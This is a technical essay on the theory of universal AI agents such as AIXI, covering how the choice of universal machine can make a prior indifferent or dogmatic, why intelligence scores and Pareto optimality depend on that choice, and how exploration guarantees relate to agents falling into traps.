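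The small penalty also applies only to an exact predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor that approximates the ideal mixture, with an average excess loss of at most $\eta$ bits. Its extra error in an environment of weight $w$ can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$. To show this, they take a history that has very low probability under the mixture but that one environment produces with certainty, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. If the history has probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture and $\eta$ is 0.001, they can replace 1,048 predictions. This adds 524 to the squared error in that environment, while the average excess loss across environments stays within 0.001 bits.

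When the test environments come from a different machine's prior, Li and Teng's bound on the average excess error grows like $c + 4^c\eta$, where $c$ is the interpreter's length in bits. The second term is zero for an exact predictor, because $\eta$ is zero, but with an approximate predictor a 10-bit interpreter multiplies $\eta$ by about a million.

### From extra bits to prior weights

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that adding a constant to $K$ multiplies an environment's weight, $2^{-K}$, by a constant. An interpreter of $c$ bits can therefore change a weight by a factor of up to $2^c$. If the weights must add up to 1, rescaling them can contribute another factor of $2^c$, which gives the factor of $4^c$.

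A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of program text, and $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$. An environment with a weight of $10^{-30}$ on one machine could therefore have nearly all the weight on another. Few decisions would stay the same under every change of that size. The short-sighted lever agent keeps its preference only for factors below 9, but interpreters of two bits in each direction already allow a factor of 16.

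Changing the universal machine can change the prior weights of hypotheses by a factor of up to 2^100. This changes a predictor's total log loss by at most 100 bits, the logarithm of that factor, but an agent's decisions depend on the factor itself.

Leike and Hutter constructed two machines to make AIXI misbehave, and both meet the full technical definition of universality, so this is more than a gap in the proofs.

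### The indifference prior

The simpler construction is for an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about its first $m$ rewards. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Starting from an ordinary machine $U$, Leike and Hutter build a machine $U'$ that treats the first $m$ bits of any program as a key. Whenever the $k$-th bit of the key is 1, $U'$ flips the agent's $k$-th action. It runs the rest of the program as $U$ would, but with the altered actions as input.

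A key of all zeros flips nothing, so $U'$ can still run everything that $U$ can. But every program of $U$ now appears $2^m$ times with equal weight, once for each key. Whichever action the agent takes, half of the weight is on keys that flip it. The probabilities of the first $m$ observations and rewards therefore don't depend on its actions, and every policy is optimal.

For the lever agent with a lifetime of one pull, the steady lever was worth 0.5 and the uncertain lever 0.26. On the scrambled machine, each lever is equally likely to work like the steady one or the uncertain one, so both are worth 0.38. A longer life would not help the agent tell them apart, because each step has its own bit of the key, which the agent cannot infer from earlier steps.

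This machine is easier to dismiss than the second construction because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, somebody has to choose $m$ in advance, and the result no longer holds for an agent that lives longer than $m$ steps.

### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$, we can define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from $\pi$. We then construct a new prior that puts a weight of $1/2$ on $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/2$ on $\xi$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. These weights are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total.

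The result is still a universal prior, because every environment with positive weight in $\xi$ keeps some positive weight, which is all that universality requires. For the same reason, mixing a universal prior with any environment in the class gives another universal prior, as long as that environment's share of the mixture is less than 1.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and that under $\xi$ the value $V$ of continuing to do so is greater than $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter prove that $\pi$'s next action is then the only optimal one:

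1. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the history the same probability, so their shares are still $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
2. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, the expected reward is $V$ in both, so the value is $V$, which is more than $\varepsilon$.
3. If the agent departs, $\nu$ pays nothing and $\xi$ pays at most 1. The value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

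With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the share of $\nu$ is 0.990 and departing from the policy is worth at most 0.0099. The agent will therefore keep following a policy that earns 0.02, even if another would earn 0.9 in its actual environment.

Experience does not weaken the effect of this prior, because the shares in step 1 stay the same as long as the agent follows $\pi$. A single reward above zero after departing from $\pi$ would refute $\nu$, but the agent does not depart, so it never sees one. The agent can still learn how good $\pi$ is. If the expected future reward of $\pi$ drops below $\varepsilon$, the proof no longer applies and the agent may depart.

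A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to an arbitrarily bad policy, provided the policy earns some reward. For example, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right. That policy earns an average of one third per bit, which is less than random guessing would earn. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses repeatedly among levers with unknown rewards, the same prior can keep AIXI on any lever that gives some reward.

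Leike and Hutter derive a stronger corollary for a discounting agent. They choose a number of steps $k$ beyond which rewards hardly count, and a threshold low enough that the agent follows $\pi$ for all $k$ steps. This brings AIXI's value arbitrarily close to $\pi$'s in every environment. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy, computable or not, is uniquely optimal under some universal prior, at least on the histories that policy produces.

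### How little weight the threat needs

The proof gives 99% of the prior's weight to a threat because it has to work for every policy worth more than $\varepsilon$. A much smaller weight is enough when the favoured policy is reasonably good. So even if nobody would choose a prior that extreme, a universal prior with more moderate contamination could have the same problem.

The threshold follows from a short derivation that is not in the paper. Let the base prior $\xi$ have weight $1-\delta$ and the punishing environment $\nu$ have weight $\delta$. Suppose the favoured policy earns 0.8 under $\xi$, and the best plan starting with a different action earns 0.9 under $\xi$.

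1. The favoured policy earns 0.8 in $\xi$ and also in $\nu$, which copies $\xi$. Its value is 0.8 whatever $\delta$ is.
2. The alternative earns 0.9 in $\xi$ and 0 in $\nu$, so its value is $0.9(1-\delta)$.
3. The agent stays with the favoured policy if $0.8 > 0.9(1-\delta)$, which means

$$\delta > 1 - \frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.11$$

In general, the threat's weight has to exceed 1 minus the ratio of the favoured policy's value to the alternative's. (The tolerance $D/(D+G)$ gives the same figure, with a gap $D$ of 0.1 and a contaminant that favours staying by $G = 0.8$.) When the alternative is worth 0.9, the threat needs a weight of only about 0.011 to keep the agent on a favoured policy that earns 0.89, but about 0.44 if that policy earns 0.5. If the favoured policy earns 0.01 and the alternative is worth 1, the weight has to exceed 0.99, and the published weight of $1/(1+0.01) = 0.9901$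 is just above that.

The smaller weight is less reliable at keeping the agent on the favoured policy, because the condition must hold again at every later step. If the agent comes to expect only 0.5 from that policy while the alternative still looks worth 0.9, a weight of 0.15 will no longer be enough. If the condition keeps holding, the agent can forgo a modest improvement forever because of a hypothesis it considers fairly unlikely.

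A very simple machine can produce such a prior. Suppose it reads one extra bit at the start of every program. If the bit is 0, it runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. If the bit is 1, it does the same until the agent departs from $\pi$, and from then on outputs zero reward. Programs that begin with 1 have half the prior weight, which is enough to keep the agent following $\pi$ if $\pi$ earns more than half as much as the best alternative.

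This one-bit machine also meets a stricter definition of universality. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) distinguishes Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine from the weaker property that Kolmogorov used. Solomonoff required that for every other machine there be a fixed string that, when placed in front of any program, makes the universal machine run that program as the other machine would. If the ordinary machine meets this requirement, so does the one-bit machine, because we can put a 0 in front of each of those strings.

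### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

A natural response to all this is to say that some agents are simply better than others, and that a good measure of performance would expose a dogmatic AIXI as a bad one. The best-known candidate is a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is its value in every computable environment, averaged with universal weights:

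$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi$$

This is the value of $\pi$ in the mixture. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as long as the agent and the measure use the same machine.

When the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. To prove this, Leike and Hutter start from the least intelligent policy on the measure's machine, the one that minimizes expected reward. Some computable policy scores almost as badly by storing the minimizer's first $k$ actions in a table and ignoring what comes later. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate that computable policy.

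One can also keep the agent fixed and change the prior used to score it. Take an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under a universal prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. By the same methods, any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine.

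Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the Legg-Hutter intelligence score is entirely subjective. More recently, Genewein and colleagues use the score to informally ground the idea of a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, with AIXI at the end. They say that they don't mean this literally, and their caution is warranted because the order of agents along the continuum depends on the choice of machine.

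Pareto optimality does not use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal holds for every universal prior. Unfortunately, Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose a rival policy beats $\pi$ in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces this history and then gives full reward forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and none if it doesn't. $\pi$ does better than the rival in that environment, so the rival does not do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment.

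Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but only because every policy satisfies it when the class contains every computable environment. For each policy, such a class includes an environment that favors it, and only the prior's weights determine how much that environment should count.

### Where the threat fails

Leike and Hutter note that almost any Bayesian agent is vulnerable to a dogmatic prior if we can freely reweight its hypotheses. They give two exceptions.

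The first is predicting a sequence with a horizon of one step, so that the agent cares only about its next reward. If the sequence is deterministic and the reward is 1 for a correct bit and 0 for a wrong one, the agent makes fewer than $1/w$ mistakes, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true program. The true program gives a reward of 1 for the correct bit, so that bit's weighted reward is always at least $w$. The agent can choose the wrong bit only if programs with a combined weight of at least $w$ give it a positive reward. When the reward turns out to be 0, all of those programs are refuted at once. Since the total weight is at most 1 and the true program is never refuted, this can happen fewer than $1/w$ times.

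The short-sighted lever agent also has a horizon of one step, but it gets stuck because the steady lever's reward of 0.5 doesn't refute any of its hypotheses. In the prediction task, by contrast, the agent sees a reward of zero after every mistake. The bound on mistakes is weaker than it looks, though, because a machine that makes the true program 100 bits longer multiplies the bound by $2^{100}$.

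The second exception concerns Markov decision processes, environments in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Such a process is ergodic if the agent can always reach any state from any other, so it contains no traps. If the prior covers only ergodic processes and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit, the agent's value converges to the best possible value whatever weights the prior assigns. The threat of permanent punishment cannot deter the agent, because such punishment is impossible in every environment in the class.

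The growing horizon is also necessary. Under geometric discounting, an agent is equally patient at every age, so it can decide early on that a test is not worth running and never reconsider. If the reward at step $t$ instead has weight $1/(t(t+1))$, then at any time $t$ half of the remaining weight lies more than $t$ steps ahead. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, so a test it rejected at first eventually becomes worth running.

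Both exceptions work by restricting the problem rather than the prior. The second has limited use for safety because it assumes every mistake is reversible. Another remedy is to give the agent an explicit drive to explore, but this has its own dangers.

### The search for a natural machine

The one-bit machine would only be chosen deliberately, and one might hope to define a natural machine in a way that excludes it. An obvious test requires short interpreters in both directions between a candidate and some ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter derive upper bounds on the lengths of these interpreters for their two constructions. In the table, $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program on the ordinary machine $U$ that describes $U$ itself.

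| Rigged machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior, policy $\pi$, threshold $\varepsilon$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant |

The test would detect the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since a lifetime of a million steps adds a million bits. It hardly counts against the dogmatic prior, where ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mostly on how hard the policy is to describe, and "do nothing" has a very short description. The test also needs a reference machine, so it only replaces one choice of machine with another.

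Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine. He imagined feeding random bits to a machine until it begins to emulate another machine, feeding random bits to that one, and so on. If this process settled into a stable distribution, the machines it visited most often would be the easiest for others to emulate, which would be a good sense of "natural". The process never settles when all machines are included. It does settle on some smaller sets, but suitably relabelling all the machines in such a set gives another set that is just as good a candidate.

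Averaging over machines does not avoid the problem either, because one must still choose how to weight them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines themselves and shows that, if it includes all the universal ones, the resulting predictors form the same class as before. It concludes that any class of machines with especially desirable properties would have to restrict the weights.

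*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests settling the choice of machine by convention. Everyone would agree on a "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that people would converge on without negotiating, chosen so that the interpreters they care about are short. This would stop anyone from picking a machine after the fact to get the conclusion they want, but it would not show that the agreed machine leads to good actions.

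A stricter policy is to accept only claims that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts this policy for a theory of prediction, as is usual in this branch of mathematics. Very few claims about agents meet this standard. AIXI's estimates of the value of its own behaviour converge to the truth on every machine, but hardly any claim about which action it will take holds for every machine, because a dogmatic prior can produce nearly any behaviour that earns a reward.

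Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and that first principles motivate it. This seems to conflict with the 2015 paper, though Hutter co-wrote both. The two can be reconciled if the claim is about the class of universal priors. There are good reasons to give every computable environment some weight, and to give more weight to those with shorter programs. But these reasons don't determine which prior in the class to use, and different priors lead to different actions. Sterkenburg doubts even the reasons for favoring short programs. The proof that universal predictors succeed requires only that they give every candidate some weight, and the same predictors can be written in a form that gives short programs no special role.

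Genewein and colleagues concede some of this when they discuss the theory's shortcomings. They write that the choice of machine, though often considered irrelevant, may matter in practice, and they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor or agent on it. This is sensible engineering, but it replaces a choice of machine with a choice of data. Li and Teng's result applies to the trained predictor, which is approximate and can still fail badly in environments that are rare in the data.

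In the example with values of 0.8 and 0.9, a single punishing environment needs a weight above 0.11, which means a program of at most 3 bits. On a machine that nobody rigged, a program that describes a policy, detects departures from it and otherwise imitates the rest of the prior will be much longer than that, so someone has to build a dogmatic prior of this kind. But nobody has shown what effect all the punishing environments have together. An ordinary universal prior contains countless environments that punish leaving a given policy and countless others that punish staying with it, and the agent's behaviour depends on the balance between them. (It also contains short programs that may simulate deceivers, which is a separate problem.) The 2015 results therefore establish that calling AIXI's prior universal is no evidence that it would behave well, but not that it would misbehave on an ordinary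 machine.

### Catastrophe and the choice of programming language

The same dependence turns up in a definition meant for judging agents. Marklund and colleagues want to separate catastrophic performance from the merely disappointing kind, and do so with two reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what the designer can expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for an $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

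$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

A robot that breaks a vase lands slightly below the baseline. An agent that undoes everything people have built lands near the orthogonal value.

One way to make "unrelated to human preferences" precise is to take the probability distribution over courses of events that has the shortest program, and require the events to be independent of what the designer wants. The shortest program depends on the programming language, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine.

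Marklund and colleagues' main illustration is the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build structures out of blocks. In a world of a billion cells with 440 types of block, a Python program that makes every arrangement equally likely needs only 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening and closing. A random arrangement is rubble, which is a disaster for someone who has spent years building a city. They argue that no other program of 12 symbols or fewer is likely to do better, because describing parks and buildings takes more symbols than that. For the same reason, a program that short is unlikely to produce the outcome the designer would find worst.

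They expect the argument to carry over to all commonly used languages. They also prove a bound that holds in every language satisfying a weak assumption, that a simple distribution cannot put much probability on any one complex state. But the language also determines which states are complex. They acknowledge that one could construct a language in which the best possible *Minecraft* world has the shortest description. The orthogonal value might then be higher than the baseline. With a baseline of 8 and an orthogonal value of 10, for example, the threshold for $\eta = 0.5$ would be 9, so not deploying the agent would count as catastrophic. They reply that such languages are "pathological", but leave open why simple states in ordinary languages should be undesirable.

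By itself, that reply is no better than calling the dogmatic machine unnatural. But the definition has some protection that AIXI lacks, because the simple course of events must be independent of the designer's preferences. In the worked example, a grid of 48 by 48 squares, the designer's favourite square and most hated square are equally likely to be anywhere. Every square therefore has an expected reward of zero, so the orthogonal value is zero in every language, compared with a baseline of about 7.8. A rigged language can raise the orthogonal value only by singling out states that the designer was already expected to like. The grid has no such states, but the real world does, since almost anyone would prefer a working city to rubble, so there the definition relies on people choosing an ordinary language.

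## Exploration

An agent that earns a moderate reward has to keep deciding whether to try something else. According to Leike, exploring gives up immediate reward and may lead into a trap, but it may also bring more reward in the long run. A Bayes-optimal agent makes this decision by comparing whole policies, without a special rule for exploration. The value of a policy that starts by exploring includes the reward the agent would later earn by acting on what it learns. The agent explores if that later gain, averaged over its prior, exceeds the reward it gives up in the meantime.

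### What a test is worth

Suppose the lever agent, which previously maximized only its next reward, now plans ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$. The steady lever still gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 in the generous environment, which has weight $p$, and 0.2 in the stingy one. The threshold below comes from a direct calculation, not from the literature.

1. A reward from the uncertain lever multiplies the odds of the generous environment by four and a failure divides them by four, so only the number of rewards minus the number of failures matters. For an agent close to indifference, the best trial is to pull the uncertain lever until failures outnumber rewards, then go back to the steady lever for good.
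2. Let $T$ be the length of the trial and $\varphi$ the average of $\gamma^T$. If the lever pays with probability $s$, then $\varphi = \gamma(1-s) + \gamma s\varphi^2$, because a failure on the first pull ends the trial, while a reward means that failures have two steps to make up instead of one. The solution is 0.213 in the generous environment and 0.850 in the stingy one.
3. The trial takes up a share $1-\varphi$ of the total discount weight. In the generous environment it gains 0.3 per pull over the steady lever, or $0.3 \times 0.787 = 0.236$ in all. In the stingy environment it loses $0.3 \times 0.150 = 0.045$.
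4. The agent runs the trial if $0.236p > 0.045(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.16$.

An agent that starts at $p = 0.17$ therefore tries the uncertain lever, and an agent that starts at 0.15 never does. For the second agent, trying the lever is worth only 0.0028 (0.28%) less than not trying it. But if the environment is generous, that agent earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 0.8, and it never observes anything that would reveal the mistake.

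The threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient, from 0.5 for the short-sighted agent to 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but it never reaches zero under geometric discounting. An agent that starts above the threshold can still abandon the better lever. In the generous environment, the agent that starts at 0.17 has a one-in-four chance of seeing failures outnumber rewards at some point, and if that happens, it never pulls that lever again.

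### Asymptotic optimality

No agent can be sure of acting optimally from the start in an environment it doesn't know, so theorists ask whether it does so eventually. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two versions of this standard in 2011. Both use the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's own policy, measured from the agent's current history onwards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, this gap tends to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap's average over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) uses a third version, optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to tend to 0.

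One of their examples has two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. An agent that pulls the second lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not strongly optimal, because it keeps making mistakes and its value at each one is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum. It is weakly optimal, because the mistakes become so rare that the average gap goes to zero.

None of these definitions includes prior weights, so they can be used to judge an agent without first choosing a prior. AIXI fails all of them, as Laurent Orseau proved in 2010. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) states that if the class contains every computable environment, then for any Bayes-optimal policy there is an environment in the class where, after some time, the gap is exactly one half at every step. This holds for every choice of weights, so changing the prior only changes which environments the agent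 fails in.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the prior assigns probability one half to it always giving 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying action 1 at the first step is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 always gives 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. If action 1 starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent receives 0.5 forever instead of 1, which is the gap in Orseau's theorem.

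No deterministic agent, Bayesian or not, can be strongly optimal. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no such agent can guarantee a final gap smaller than a quarter in all computable environments. Whether a randomizing agent could do better was still an open question in 2016. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that one can, by presenting a strongly optimal agent called Inq.

### Adding a drive to explore

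Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward altogether. They maximize information gain, which is the fall in the entropy of their beliefs about which environment they are in. The expected gain from the next observation is

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far an environment's predictions are from the mixture's. For the lever agent at $p = 0.15$, a pull of the uncertain lever yields 0.147 bits on average and a pull of the steady lever yields none. A knowledge-seeker with that prior would pull the lever that the reward-seeker leaves alone. The definition matters, though. Two earlier versions sought improbable observations instead of information, and a source of random noise, such as a detuned television, holds their attention forever.

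Lattimore's agent BayesExp combines knowledge-seeking with AIXI. It normally maximizes expected reward, but it also calculates how much information a knowledge-seeking policy would gain. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which shrinks towards zero over time, the agent follows that policy for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all of the discount weight. Inq instead explores with a probability that depends on how much it could learn from trials of various lengths. Both agents gradually stop exploring because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn.

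The finite-entropy condition rules out the standard universal prior. Describing the $n$th environment in a list takes at most about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, so under the weight $2^{-K}$ it contributes at least on the order of $1/(n\log n)$ to the entropy, and the sum of these terms is infinite. A slightly steeper penalty, such as $2^{-1.01K}$, makes the entropy finite. The guarantees therefore cover a very wide range of priors, but not quite all of them.

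Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, needs no measure of information. The version that Leike and colleagues study works like this:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights on what happened, and draw again.

Under Thompson sampling, the posterior weight of the true environment never tends to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also draws environments that wrongly imply a better policy exists, and refutes them by trying that policy. Leike and colleagues prove that the method is optimal in mean. It is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each test for a whole horizon. In their counterexample, the agent keeps returning to a two-step test that doesn't increase its reward. Halfway through the test, the gap between the optimal value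 and the agent's value is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, or 0.045 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

The prior still determines how long this takes. As long as a Thompson sampler has pulled only the steady lever, each draw picks the generous environment with probability $p$, so the average wait is $1/p$ horizons. The wait is about seven horizons at $p = 0.15$ and a million at $p = 10^{-6}$. Changing the universal machine can change $p$ and so lengthen the wait enormously. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence and think none is likely to exist for classes this large.

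Thompson sampling can also explore when there is little to gain. Suppose one lever always pays 0.999, and one of 100 other levers pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that sticks with the first lever forgoes a total reward of 0.1. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one and forgoes about 50.

Optimistic agents act as if they were in the most favourable environment that the evidence still allows. An optimistic lever agent would try the uncertain lever at any $p$ above zero. But Cohen and colleagues note that optimism yields weak optimality only in restricted classes of environments. It struggles in the class of all computable environments because there is always one in which some untried sequence of actions leads to full reward forever, and after the agent refutes that one, it moves on to the next.

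All these guarantees assume that the true environment is in the agent's class of environments. They hold if the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, however small, but not if it gives it zero weight. For example, a Thompson sampler with only the stingy environment in its class would never pull the uncertain lever. The assumption is hard to defend for an agent in a world with other agents like itself, because AIXI's class leaves out any world that contains AIXI.

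### Agents that predict their own returns

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward it will collect over a fixed number of steps, using a mixture of predictors trained on its own past returns. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin $\varepsilon$, the gap eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ under suitable settings. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the proof requires $\tau$ to be at most 0.001.

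The proof needs the mixture to include the true distribution of the agent's returns, rather than needing the class to include the true environment. Those returns depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the mixture, so the condition is circular. It can be satisfied with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. If another policy has controlled the agent until now, AIXI will still learn to act optimally wherever any agent could. AIQI may not, because it judges an action by the returns that followed it under the other policy, even if that policy then acted badly.

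Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It models both the environment and its own future behaviour, and picks the action that would have the highest value if it went on behaving as its self-model predicts. According to Kim and Lee, the original proof that it becomes optimal rests on unjustified assumptions. They remove the need for these assumptions by adding random exploration, which leaves a gap from optimality that depends on the exploration rate.

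| Agent | Guarantee | Conditions beyond having the truth in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Optimal in mean | Countable class |
| BayesExp | Weakly optimal | Finite-entropy prior; effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | Strongly optimal | Finite-entropy prior; geometric or similar discounting |
| Optimistic agents | Weakly optimal | Restricted class of environments |
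| AIQI | Gap eventually at most ε | Predictors include the agent's true returns; random actions never stop |
| Self-AIXI with random exploration | Gap eventually small | Self-model includes the agent's true policy; random actions never stop |

### Experiments in small mazes

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments with computable approximations of several of these agents. The standard maze had 10 by 10 tiles, one of which contained a hidden dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The penalty was 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. The agents could sense only the walls next to them and planned six steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$. The results are averages over 50 runs.

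The choice of model class had a large effect. In the first class, the agent knew the maze's layout and was unsure only where the dispenser was, giving every tile equal weight. In the second, it held a separate belief about the contents of each tile. The approximation of AIXI nearly stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either class, but it explored more of the maze and earned more reward with the second. With the first, finding the dispenser removed all of the agent's uncertainty, so it stayed there.

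Even a pure knowledge-seeker's exploration depended on its model class. In the experiments Aslanides reports in *AIXIjs*, the agent that maximizes information gain visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps when it held separate beliefs about each tile, but 77.2% when it was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. With the simpler class, it had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser, so it moved at random from then on.

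Aslanides also varied the weights themselves, giving a Bayesian agent in *AIXIjs* a dogmatic prior that kept it from exploring. Aslanides and colleagues did something close to varying the weights when they tested an agent that always acts on the simplest environment it has not yet refuted. The candidate mazes were all equally complex, so they ranked the mazes by the dispenser's position, row by row from the corner where the agent started. In a maze without randomness, this agent clearly beat the approximation of AIXI with equal weights, which tended to head deep into the maze before checking the nearby tiles. The ranking probably helped because it put nearby dispensers first, and counting from the opposite corner might well have reversed the result. The two agents also had different decision rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

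Thompson sampling usually did worse than AIXI in the first 200 steps, even though it has a better guarantee about performance in the limit. It would sample a maze, walk to the tile where that maze had its dispenser, and wait there for a full planning horizon. If the tile was more than six steps away, the agent could not plan a route to it.

### Curiosity and destruction

None of those mazes contained a trap. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because it compares policies only from the current history onwards. Once an agent is in a trap where nothing earns a reward, every policy is equally good, so the agent's policy counts as optimal.

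Cohen and colleagues prove something stronger, that an asymptotically optimal agent will be destroyed if it keeps having the opportunity. The theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities, and the true environment belongs to that class.
- In the true environment, the agent's value never approaches 1, the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

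Then any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and some computable plan of fixed length, carried out from that situation, would cause the event with at least a fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, an event counts as accessible only if the situation recurs in a positive fraction of all steps.

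The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only $n$ times, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan has been carried out $n+1$ times, and then gives full reward forever. It is computable, and nothing the agent has seen or will see contradicts it.
3. In that environment, the agent could get a value of 1 by carrying out the plan once more. It never does, and its actual value stays below 1, so the gap does not vanish. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.
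4. The agent therefore carries out every such plan infinitely often. If a plan destroys it with a probability of at least 0.01 each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

The argument doesn't use a prior, so changing the prior's weights can't protect the agent. Cohen and colleagues report that the conclusion holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even without the No Heaven Assumption.

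AIQI is optimal only up to a margin, so the theorem does not cover it, but its random actions lead to the same outcome. If one of two actions is always fatal and the agent takes a random action once in a thousand steps, it picks the fatal one by chance within 2,000 steps on average.

An agent can escape destruction only if the danger becomes inaccessible, and Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent as incapacitated. They reason that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so losing those means implies a great loss of ability. This is fair for an agent locked in a padded cell. But an agent that had filled in the only pit in its world would also meet the theorem's condition, and few people would call that agent incapacitated.

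### Insensitivity against caution

A simpler example, not from their paper, shows that the problem doesn't depend on any particular method of exploring. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5. In one environment, the first use of a risky action brings a reward of 1 forever, and in another it brings 0 forever. The two environments look identical until the agent uses the risky action, so the probability $q$ that it ever does so is the same in both. The agent misses the reward of 1 in the first environment with probability $1-q$, and gets stuck at 0 in the second with probability $q$. These two probabilities add up to 1 for every agent, whatever its prior or computing power.

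Asymptotic optimality in both environments requires $q = 1$. An agent that meets this requirement is insensitive to the prior in the long run, but it falls into the trap whenever there is one. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the risk only if it gives the treasure more than half of the weight. It can avoid the trap, but only by relying on a weight that it cannot check without taking the risk. The dogmatic prior also works because the agent relies on a weight it cannot safely check.

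The claim that AIXI explores too little can mean that it will fail in some environment, which is true under every prior. It can also mean that AIXI would do better if it explored more, which depends on whether untried actions in the actual world tend to lead to large rewards or irreversible harm. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk looks too high. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

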